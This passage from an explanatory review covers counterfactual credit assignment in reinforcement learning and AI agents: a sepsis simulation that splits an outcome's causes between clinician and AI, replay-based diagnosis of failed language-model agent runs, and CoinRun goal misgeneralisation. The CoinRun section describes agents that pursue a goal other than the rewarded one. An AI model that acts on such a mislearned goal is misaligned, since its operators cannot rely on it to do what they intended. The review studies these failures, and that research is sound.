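Li and colleagues attribute the success of φ-PPO at σ = 3 to shared noise, which cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Their simplest example is a single step with return Y = 100U + X, where the coin toss U and the action X are each 0 or 1. If the replay keeps the same U, changing X from 1 to 0 lowers the return by exactly 1, however large the effect of the coin.

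Under the replay rule, a new action no longer matches the record, so the program would toss the coin again. After an episode with X = 1 and U = 1, the recorded return of 101 would exceed the replay's by either 1 or 101. After one with X = 1 and U = 0, the difference would be either 1 or −99. The average difference over all episodes is still 1, but the coin's noise remains in the individual differences.

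In SkillLuck, noise cancels under the rule when the program replaces an action in the middle, because the replay visits the same states and reuses nearly all the recorded rewards. When the first action changes, every later state belongs to the other branch, so the program redraws everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fresh noise weakens the cancellation after a replay diverges. At σ = 3, the difference between the two returns would have a standard deviation of about 40, so the replay would be no more informative about the choice of branch than another ordinary episode.

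Their results in a related task, the Fork, make this more puzzling. Only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward there, and the noise is σ = 10. φ-PPO succeeded in all of its runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The state has to record which first action the agent took, so here too a replay with a different first action should share no noise with the original. Either the simulator gave both branches the same noise, so that the credits depend on shared noise and not on the stated assumption, or other parts of the method explain the success. Training the agent once with shared noise and once with redrawn noise, and changing nothing else, would distinguish these explanations.

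## Sepsis treatment: tracing one action through the patient and through later decisions

An action's credit measures how much the action mattered, but not how it took effect. If a doctor gives a different drug, the patient's body responds to it, and clinicians may then make different treatment decisions because the patient's condition has changed. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two routes.

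Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whom a clinician and an AI system treat together. At step 10, the AI recommended antibiotics with mechanical ventilation, the clinician followed the recommendation, and the patient later died. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had instead combined the antibiotics with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

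### The clinician and the AI

The simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). The patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose level and whether the patient has diabetes, and 20% of patients have it. There are eight treatments, one for each combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. In every round the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or chooses another. A parameter μ sets how far the clinician trusts the AI, and at the highest level of trust the clinician never overrides it. An episode counts as a success if the patient is alive after 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

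In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) designed the clinician's and the AI's policies to differ. They computed the clinician's policy from the simulator's true transition probabilities. For the AI's policy, they made antibiotics look more effective than they are and vasopressors less effective, so the AI recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would.

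### Holding one route fixed

The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action is the expected outcome of the same episode with that action, minus the recorded outcome. If the outcome Y is 1 when the patient lives and 0 when the patient dies, the effect here is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

To separate the routes, the analyst treats the action at step 10 and all the actions after it as two switches. Each can stay as recorded or take the value it would have in the counterfactual episode. This gives four average outcomes, all computed with chance events inferred from the record:

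| | Later actions as recorded | Later actions as they would be after vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation at step 10 | 0 | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors at step 10 | s | 0.82 |

In the top right cell, the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI afterwards act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors. The gain over the recorded outcome, 0.374, is the total agent-specific effect. In the bottom left cell, the patient gets vasopressors, but the clinician and the AI afterwards repeat their recorded actions, even if those no longer suit the patient. The gain here, s, is the state-specific effect.

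The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues does not use s. It starts from the bottom right cell and puts the original treatment back while leaving the later actions alone. The outcome changes by 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, which they call the reverse state-specific effect. Then

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

or 0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446. They attribute 45.6% of the effect to how the clinician and the AI would have responded, and 54.4% to the patient's state. They used 100 samples of the chance events for each estimate, so if every sample ends in survival or death, the 0.374 has a standard error of about 0.05. An even split would fit this episode about as well.

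Neither percentage measures a share of the fault. The later actions change only because the patient's condition changes, so even the agents' part of the effect starts with the patient. The 0.374 does show that different actions after step 10 could sometimes have prevented the death, even with the treatment at step 10 unchanged. But those actions were responses to a patient in a different condition, and the clinician had no reason to choose them for this one.

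### Why the two effects do not add up

Simply adding the agent-specific effect to the state-specific effect usually doesn't give the total effect, because what a treatment does can depend on what follows it. For example, suppose two patients died but would have lived after the alternative treatment. The first needed both the alternative and the later actions it would have led to. Either would have been enough to save the second.

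| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific effect | 0 | 1 |
| State-specific effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Formula: agents, state | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Opposite order: agents, state | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The parts in the formula always sum to the total effect because it changes the later actions first and the treatment second, measuring each change from where the previous one ended. Changing the treatment first would also give parts that sum to the total. For the patient in the example, that order would attribute s to the state and 0.82 − s to the agents.

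Triantafyllou and colleagues compare their result to Pearl's 2001 causal mediation formula, which divides a total effect in a similar way. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer one order. The order is a choice, as it was with the clinic's new time limit and retrained robot, and changing it reverses the answer for the two invented patients.

### Carrying the wrong object

The second environment is a grid in which two trained actors fetch and deliver objects on instructions from a Planner, a pre-trained Llama language model. Delivering a pink object to the pink location earns 180 points, and delivering a green one to the green location earns 150. Coloured cells along the way impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

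In the recorded episode, both actors deliver pink objects and the total reward is 183.2. When the second actor is forced to pick up a green object instead, the Planner sends it to the green location. The total reward in one sampled counterfactual episode is then 199.0, a gain of 15.8.

We can divide this gain by hand from the published rewards if we ignore discounting. In the sampled episode, the actor crosses four green cells with its green object and loses 55 points. With a pink object and the same random draws, it would have lost 190, which is 135 more. If the actor had kept the pink object but moved as in the new episode, the total would have been 199.0 − 135.0 = 64.0.

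| | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Through the agents' later actions | 64.0 − 183.2 = −119.2 |
| Through the state | 199.0 − 64.0 = +135.0 |
| Total | +15.8 |

The small gain is the net result of two large effects in opposite directions. The green route is bad for an actor with a pink object, but the green object makes it worth taking.

The state-specific effect is also negative. The four penalties recorded on the original route were 25 points each, which matches the reduced rate for pink cells. With a green object and the same draws, the penalties would have been 70 points each, or 180 more in total. Adding the two separate effects would predict a loss of 299.2 points, but the change gained 15.8.

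Like the researchers' estimates, these figures come from changing only the penalties. Under the grid's rules, a pink object also earns nothing at the green location. Counting that would move another 150 points from the agents' part to the state's.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the Planner's instruction and left the actor to obey it. The actor again picked up and delivered the green object, and the total effect was the same. But the effect passed entirely through the agents rather than the state, because the Planner cannot move anything itself. So the split between agents and state depends on whose action the analyst changes, even when the same events follow.

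### Dividing the agents' part

To divide the agent-specific effect between the clinician and the AI, Triantafyllou and colleagues let only some of the agents respond. Let E_C be the effect when the clinician's later actions take their counterfactual values and the AI's stay as recorded. E_AI is the reverse, and E_both is the full agent-specific effect. With two agents, the clinician's Shapley value is

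½ × E_C + ½ × (E_both − E_AI)

In the example, the larger share goes to the AI. The researchers suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not have predicted its responses, and should bear only 73.5% of the blame. This figure and the earlier ones determine the whole division:

| Route from the treatment at step 10 | Gain in survival | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |
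| AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| Clinician's later decisions | 0.157 | 19.1% |

Holding people responsible only for what they could foresee is sensible, but the 73.5% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the order in the formula. The opposite order could give the AI's responses a larger or smaller share.

A second difficulty is that the Planner in the gridworld receives a Shapley value of zero, even though it told the actor to go to the green location. Changing the Planner's instruction has no effect on the grid, whether the actor's moves are kept as recorded or also changed. An agent that only instructs others will therefore always get zero, however bad its instructions are. The sepsis AI can get a nonzero value because the patient receives its recommendation whenever the clinician does not object.

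### Dividing the patient's part

The patient's state changes in every round, and the researchers also want to know which rounds matter. For this they use the intrinsic causal contribution, a measure that Janzing and colleagues developed. Let D be the difference in outcome whose average is the reverse state-specific effect. At first D is uncertain, because the record does not fix all the chance events. The program reveals these events one round at a time and notes how much the variance of D falls:

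score of round k = (fall in variance at round k ÷ total variance of D) × reverse state-specific effect

The scores add up to the whole effect if D has any variance. The order is set by time, so averaging over orders is unnecessary. In the example, almost the entire score goes to the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the treatment.

This does not show that the vasopressors took effect at step 13. Suppose they were certain to raise the patient's blood pressure at step 11, and a chance event at step 13 then decided whether the higher pressure was enough. Step 13 would get all the credit, even though the pressure rose at step 11. The method divides an average effect according to where the uncertainty lies, so a predictable step gets no credit even if the effect could not have happened without it. If the environment and the policies are all deterministic, the method cannot divide the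 effect at all. The chance events of a round also include the agents' random choices, so a high score for a "state" may partly reflect whether the clinician happened to override the AI.

### Thousands of missed chances

For a broader test, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 episodes in which treatment failed, tried every possible alternative action, and kept the 8,728 whose estimated total effect was at least 0.8, an average of about 15 per episode. Some of these effects are probably overestimated, because selecting the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are high by chance.

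Among these actions, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, so a rule is needed to divide the joint effect between them. As expected, the clinician's share under the Shapley values fell as trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. The researchers set the level of trust themselves, so this result checks the method against a known answer.

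A path-specific effect, which Déletang and colleagues used for the key and the door, fails the same check. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, it sometimes attributed a positive effect to the clinician in episodes where the clinician accepted every recommendation. The AI's later actions are held at their recorded values, but the new treatment still acts on the patient directly, so part of that direct benefit is counted as the clinician's.

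The earlier paper also shows why the distinction matters for judging an AI. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the alternative AI recommendations with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. In those cases, the alternative would have helped largely by prompting the clinician to act differently. Someone who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI had picked the wrong drug, and retrain it to recommend a treatment that is no better for the patient.

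To divide the score among rounds, the researchers kept 437 actions with a large enough effect and variance. For most of these actions, a few rounds received nearly all of the score.

### Would an unlucky patient be unlucky under any treatment?

Like the replayed credits of Li and colleagues, all of these numbers need an assumption about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms for different variables are independent, and that each variable satisfies noise monotonicity. For this, the analyst puts the variable's possible values in an order. If u₁ and u₂ are two values of the noise and f computes the variable from its direct causes c, then

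u₁ < u₂ implies f(c, u₁) ≤ f(c, u₂) for every c

A draw that gives a low-ranked result under one treatment must then give one under the others. The gridworld arithmetic relied on this when it matched the worst green-object penalty to the worst pink-object penalty.

*Agent-Specific Effects* proves that these effects can be computed from ordinary probabilities if the assumption holds and the noise is independent. It also proves that a model of this kind can reproduce any decision process of the type studied, with any order of the values. The assumption therefore does not limit which probabilities the method can handle, but for the same reason no set of records can disprove it.

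Oberst and Sontag give an example of how much the order matters. An action can have four outcomes, and the record shows outcome 2.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise must have been between 0.25 and 0.50, and the alternative then leads to outcome 3. If they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, the noise was in the same range, but the alternative leads to outcome 4. If outcome 3 were death and outcome 4 recovery, the order would decide whether we conclude that the alternative would have saved the patient. Outcome 3 is also an odd result under the first order, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

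The assumption seems doubtful for patients. It is most plausible for a single measurement such as blood pressure, whose values have an obvious order. Even then, a patient with a resistant infection may do badly on antibiotics and respond normally to vasopressors. Patients' overall conditions have no obvious order, since it is unclear whether low blood pressure with good oxygen levels should rank above or below good blood pressure with low oxygen levels. Independence is also hard to believe outside a simulator, because an unrecorded trait such as frailty would affect the patient in every round.

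Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis analysis with five other randomly chosen orders, and the average shares followed similar trends. But averages over thousands of actions can stay the same even when individual episodes change a lot. *Agent-Specific Effects* also uses a task with a known causal model, in which six agents move through a small network. Assuming a wrong order in that task could cause large errors. The exact reverse of the right order did little harm, as expected, because reversing an order pairs up the same outcomes. The pattern with trust is therefore fairly secure, but the 0.82 for one patient is not. Recomputing that episode under many orders would show how much its numbers change.

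Another approach is to compute a range that covers many noise models. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest this themselves, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) has since derived such bounds for single agents. The bounds also account for the uncertainty from estimating transition probabilities with limited data. This matters for real patients because a dose change that prevents a death under the best estimate may fail under other estimates that fit the data equally well. The paper's program searches for the smallest set of changed actions that reaches a required return under every model considered.

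Without further assumptions, the bounds often run from 0 to 1, and they become less informative over a sequence of steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. These assumptions are weaker than assuming a fixed order but no easier to test. Their method also does not divide an effect between agents and states.

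### What counts as saving the patient

The decomposition takes the outcome Y as given. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Y records whether the patient would have survived the round in which they actually died, so a patient who would have died one round later counts as saved. The later paper follows that set-up closely. If the 0.82 uses the same definition, it is an upper limit on the chance that vasopressors would have kept the patient alive for all 20 rounds or until discharge.

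The simulator's rule for success also hides a difference between the AI's policy and the clinician's. In 1,000 sampled episodes, the two led to similar numbers of bad outcomes, but the clinician's patients tended to leave hospital earlier, while the AI's tended to stay alive without being fully cured until the episode ended. The rule counts both results as successes, although patients and hospitals would presumably prefer the earlier discharge.

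Rescoring the same simulated episodes, as with the table tennis strokes, would show how much the definition of Y matters. If Y were 1 only for patients discharged within 20 rounds, some of the 8,728 actions might no longer help, and actions that shorten a stay would start to count as helpful.

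## Language-model agents: replaying a failed run with one action changed

The estimates for the sepsis patient depend on an assumption about chance that no one can test from records. When an agent works entirely in software, an analyst can sometimes avoid this assumption by restoring the environment to its exact state before an action, changing that action, and letting the agent continue.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It writes a command, such as a database query or a refund. A program executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next command. After dozens of steps, a checker inspects the outcome and returns pass or fail. The model, together with its instructions and sampling settings, is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense because it assigns a probability to every possible next command, given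 the text so far. This is true however the model was trained. The tools and databases are part of the environment, and the checker is the outcome definition.

An agent handling a refund may skip a document, misread a date, correct itself, and then pay the wrong amount. The final result doesn't show which of these steps contributed to the failure.

### Asking people for the guilty step

Much of the recent work relies on people to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main dataset, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on questions that need web searches. Three annotators marked the "decisive error" in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

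This definition describes an experiment, but the annotators read logs instead of running it. It also assumes that the actions after the corrected one are right, so it concerns whether the task could still have been completed, not whether this agent would have completed it.

The annotators spent about 84 hours on the work, and each was initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion. In 2025, the best automated method found the labelled step in only 14.2% of runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists later results of up to 52% on the systems assembled by an algorithm and 28% on the hand-built one.

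Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

Other datasets handle disagreement differently. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed each run until all three agreed, while *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the differing answers because annotators may reasonably disagree about how the task should have gone. Annotators sometimes agree on most runs. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues collected 536 failures and asked three annotators for the earliest point where someone could usefully step in. All three independently chose the same point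 in 74% of runs.

### Changing one action and running on

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (October 2026) replace the label with an experiment. They built OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where an agent has to compensate customers for late deliveries, recall faulty products or record damaged stock. OpsWorld provides 15 basic tools for actions such as reading documents, issuing refunds and sending emails. The harder tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy or a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates. A checker compares the final records with the correct ones, and amounts must match to the cent.

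Nothing in OpsWorld is random, so the program can return to a step by repeating the recorded actions from the start. It checks that every result matches the recording exactly. A diagnosing model is told that the run failed but not why. It reads the whole run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The program removes or shortens free text in the replacement so that the diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues on its own.

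The agent still picks its later actions at random, so it may succeed this time whatever the replacement was. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo, in which the program repeats the original action at the same step and the agent continues with fresh random draws:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 continuations after the replacement action and in 5 of 10 after its original action, which serves as the placebo. The replacement then appears to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. Without the placebo, it would appear to raise it by 60, because the original action would seem certain to fail. The other 50 points come from the policy's own variation, and the recorded failure was partly bad luck. Even the 10-point difference may be noise. If both actions led to success 55% of the time, the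 replacement would still produce more successes in about two out of five such comparisons.

In an earlier method, Ma and colleagues edited an instruction in a failed run, continued the run three times, and counted the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three succeeded. An agent with a 30% chance of recovering without help would pass this test 22% of the time even if the edit were useless.

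Canale and Soulis ran five continuations for each rate. They also selected failures that were unlikely to be bad luck. The agents had 124 ordinary failures in 792 first attempts, 78 of them systematic, meaning the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then repeated the agent's action just before its first irreversible step and kept the 62 runs in which the agent recovered at most one time in five. The average run had 66 steps, and 41 of the 62 came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

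### About half the failures

Thirteen diagnosing models each examined all 62 runs. The table shows five of them, with the placebo rate worked out by subtraction.

| Diagnosing model | Success after replacement (%) | Success after original action (%) | Causal repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8 | 4.5 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5 | 5.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7 | 6.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2 | 10.9 | 42.3 |
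| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 32.3 |

Grok 4.7 had the highest score and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest. Across models, between 14 and 27 of the 62 runs succeeded in all five continuations after the replacement. Even among these carefully chosen failures, subtracting the placebo result moves DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth of the thirteen models by raw success to ninth, because it more often chose steps from which the agent could recover anyway.

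The ranking is weak evidence of which model is better, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised that setting.

The kind of replacement that works is also evidence about the policy. Many successful replacements only made the agent read something it had skipped. The agent then did the rest itself, so it could use the information but had failed to look for it. A replacement that issues the correct refund is weaker evidence about the policy, because the diagnosing model has done the calculation for the agent. The two kinds had similar average effects, of 41.1 and 46.5 points. In 17 of the 33 runs that involved images, the agent had never opened one, and these runs were easier to repair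 than those in which it had.

There were five runs that no model repaired. The agent's policy may still be at fault in these runs, since a run can contain several independent mistakes and the diagnosing model may correct only one. Repair averaged 13.4 points for runs with at least three kinds of error in the final records, compared with 73.5 for runs that lacked only a refund and a proper email.

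### A bad email, or an unlucky one?

In one 44-step run, the agent paid a customer's refunds and then, at step 43, sent an email that did not pass the checker. The diagnosing models proposed different changes.

| Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email (nine models) | 43 of 45 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 for each | 0 of 5 |
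| 34 | Look up another order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the last row, the program repeats the original refund at step 42, which leaves everything as it was just before the email, and the agent then writes a new email. The agent succeeded in 3 of 5 of these continuations, compared with 1 of 5 when the program made it resend the recorded email. So the agent may usually write a better email than the recorded one.

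With Q and V now standing for success rates, the repair by a model whose email always worked splits into two parts:

Q(s, new email) − Q(s, recorded email) = [Q(s, new email) − V(s)] + [V(s) − Q(s, recorded email)]

or 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.4. The first part is how far the new email improves on the agent's usual choice, and the second is how far the recorded email fell below it. Five continuations are far too few to trust the even split. But the example shows that the placebo removes luck after the chosen step and leaves in any luck at the step itself. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the agent would want a third set of continuations, in which the agent chooses afresh at that step.

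### Do labels find the steps that matter?

In place of human labels, Canale and Soulis used the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, in 87% of runs, but ranked only eighth on causal repair. The repair ranking is so uncertain that this mismatch is weak evidence against labels. In fact, diagnoses at the consensus step repaired more on average than diagnoses at other steps (48.1 points against 30.5).

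Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests to check each fix. They estimated V, the agent's chance of success from each point, using about 331 continuations per run. A step that loses the task should make V fall.

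Four language models acting as judges had marked the first mistake in these runs. At 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested directly, V did not fall, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. One human annotator also labelled some of the runs, and V did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from those labels. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest fall came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, often when the agent adopted a wrong idea about the bug. Shah similarly argues that an agent usually does not decide on a harmful action at the step that carries it out.

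Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels matched the step with the largest fall in the chance of success, but that figure overstates the judges' inaccuracy. In simulations, the researchers' own procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time, because many runs lose their chance of success gradually. The direct tests at the marked steps are better evidence, although 16 continuations on each side can miss a small fall.

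V also fails to detect mistakes that the agent always makes. In a deterministic environment, a fall in V is the negative of the action's advantage, so always consulting the outdated policy causes no fall, just as always holding instead of betting showed no lack of skill. An annotator could still correctly call that step a mistake, and ReplayRCA could reward a replacement for it. Shen and colleagues reduced the problem with V by choosing tasks that the agent completed in two to six of eight attempts.

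Naagarajan and Streif raise a different objection, that some failures have no decisive step. They studied τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and searched for the first change to the database that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and by convention that point was labelled as the decisive step. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in three groups of runs. That accuracy results from the convention and does not carry over to every labelled dataset. On Who&When, always naming the first, the middle or the last step was right at most 16% of the time. In ReplayRCA, forcing one model to choose the last step cut its repair score from 45.2 to 28.1.

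Labels and replays can also differ because a label marks where a failure began, while a replay shows whether changing a given step would have avoided it. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Reading the policy or correcting the refund amount could each save the run, but the failure began at step 5. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Canale and Soulis accept that a study of why agents fail still needs labels of the origin. A replay is better for testing whether a proposed correction works.

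One could also create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only cases where the outcome changed. These labels rest on interventions, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves. A placebo would help here too, because an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time from some point will fail in one continuation out of five even after a harmless edit.

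### What a successful repair cannot blame

ReplayRCA changes one action and holds the tools, the documents, the checker and the agent's model fixed. A repair therefore shows that a different choice would have helped under these conditions, but it doesn't test whether different conditions would have helped the same agent. For example, an engineer could give the memo with the innocuous title a clear one and rerun the agent, as the analysts did when they moved the pill in the grass-sand maze. If the agent then read the memo and succeeded, changing the title would be as good an intervention as changing the policy.

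Separate evidence suggests that these failures owe much to the policies. Another small model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, passed all 90 of its recall tasks and, across difficulty levels, 91% to 94% of its late-delivery tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 43% to 93% of its recall tasks and 53% to 63% of its late-delivery tasks. Both models had the same tools and the same kinds of task, so Qwen is comparable to agent B in the maze example.

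The choice of runs can also exclude failures caused by the environment. Canale and Soulis excluded failures caused by infrastructure errors, and the annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) left out runs that failed only because an outside service timed out, since this was not the agent's fault. These exclusions are reasonable when testing ways to find agents' mistakes, but an operator can't use the share of failures due to the policy in such a dataset to estimate how often the policy is to blame in practice.

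In Ma and colleagues' experiments, some corrected instructions had no effect because the web-browsing agent's tools could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly. After the researchers fixed both problems, corrected instructions worked on three tasks where they had failed before. The researchers don't report whether the agent could have solved these tasks with the better tools and the original instructions.

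The replay also uses the same checker as the original run. If that checker wrongly rejects good work, a "repair" may just be an action that happens to satisfy the faulty rule.

### When the world cannot be put back

Few real environments are as easy to replay as OpsWorld. Even with each software task in its own container, Shen and colleagues could exactly replay only 70 of 94 runs, because the other 24 printed output that varied between executions. They excluded those 24, so their results describe environments that behave the same way each time.

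Suppose instead that an agent calls a search service that times out half the time. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.8 if the search works and 0.4 if it doesn't, so its chance of success before the search is 0.6. In the recorded run, the search times out and V falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The whole drop is bad luck in Pan and Schölkopf's sense, since searching was the agent's usual choice, but in the record it looks like a bad step.

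The placebo can introduce the same error. Suppose a diagnosing model proposes the identical search, and the program runs it live but reuses the recorded timeout for the placebo. The repair score is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though the action hasn't changed. The program must call the service again in both cases so that the score averages zero. It also needs enough continuations to average over both the service's failures and the agent's random choices.

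Some environments cannot be restored, such as a live website or a customer who has already read an email. Published logs are also not enough to rerun a system, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures from Who&When's tasks, saving a checkpoint at every step. Luan and colleagues offer a partial substitute called SymTrace, which records every response from the model and the tools. On replay, it restarts the system and returns the recorded responses up to the chosen step, provided each request matches the record. Everything after that step runs live.

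Replaying the beginning in this way reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of executions, compared with 67.97% when the whole task ran again. Outcomes varied even though the researchers had set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to remove most of its randomness. A single targeted correction repaired 20.15% of the failures, while the best method that reran the whole task repaired 6.90% in up to three attempts. This suggests that the corrections did more than give the agents another chance, but a full rerun starts from the beginning, so it is not a matched control for correcting a single step.

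The recorded responses restore what the agent has read, and so its memory (m in DeepMind's notation), but not the state of the world (w). Luan and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if someone resets, isolates or restores the relevant outside state. If a website has added the missing information since the original run, a replacement action may succeed for that reason alone. Alternating runs of the placebo and the replacement over the same period would expose both to the same changes. Alternating would not help if the first continuation altered the site, for example by buying the last ticket.

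## Moved coins, cheating runs and faulty tests: changing what counts as success

A replay changes an action and keeps the checker. An analyst can instead keep every recorded episode and change only the rule that scores it. This needs no simulator or assumption about chance, because the events in the episode stay the same. Changing the rule can turn a failure into a success, as a longer time limit did for some of the delivery robot's trips, and then there is no failure to attribute to the policy.

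### A coin that was always in the same place

The best-known case comes from the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Collecting it earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

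The table scores five kinds of episode under two definitions of success, assuming that the game still ends when the character touches the coin.

| Episode | Got the coin | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent gets there | 1 | 1 |
| Coin at the end, agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Coin moved, agent runs past it to the end | 0 | 1 |
| Coin moved, agent dies before reaching either | 0 | 0 |
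| Coin moved, agent bumps into it on the way | 1 | 0 |

Only the first two rows could occur in training, and the columns agree in both. A learning algorithm receives rewards only from the episodes it runs. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end would have produced the same rewards at the same steps as rewarding it for getting the coin, so with the same random seed the algorithm would have produced the same network. The training episodes therefore contain no information about whether the designers wanted the agent to get the coin or reach the end.

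The third row shows a failure only if success means getting the coin rather than reaching the end of the level. In that case, the failure is due to the policy, because agents trained with some moved coins do collect them in such levels.

Scoring the episodes both ways also separates two kinds of failure. An agent that dies early fails under both definitions, while an agent that runs past the coin fails under only one. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability and the second goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

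The last row of the table makes the scores harder to interpret. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than a simple program that picked at random among three rightward moves (55.50%). The paper suggests that this difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The success rate under "got the coin" therefore mostly reflects how often the coin happens to lie in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar baseline for a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so they may not have ignored it completely.

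### How low is a low reward?

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some unknown reward function R. The other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

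p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

A policy misgeneralises if its paths are on average more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation and it earns a low reward in the new setting. The researchers tested this definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that headed straight to the goal's old position, −log p averaged 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so these paths were far more probable under the agent explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the averages were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers did not apply it to their CoinRun agents.

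*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward. This matters for the agent that gets 59% of the coins, because its reward is low by the standard of an agent that fetches every coin but ordinary by the standard of a program that only moves right.

### The end, the wall or the right?

"Reached the end" is only a guess about what the agent learned to do. It might have learned to run right, or to head for the wall that always stood beside the coin, and all three look the same in the moved-coin levels. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and went through.

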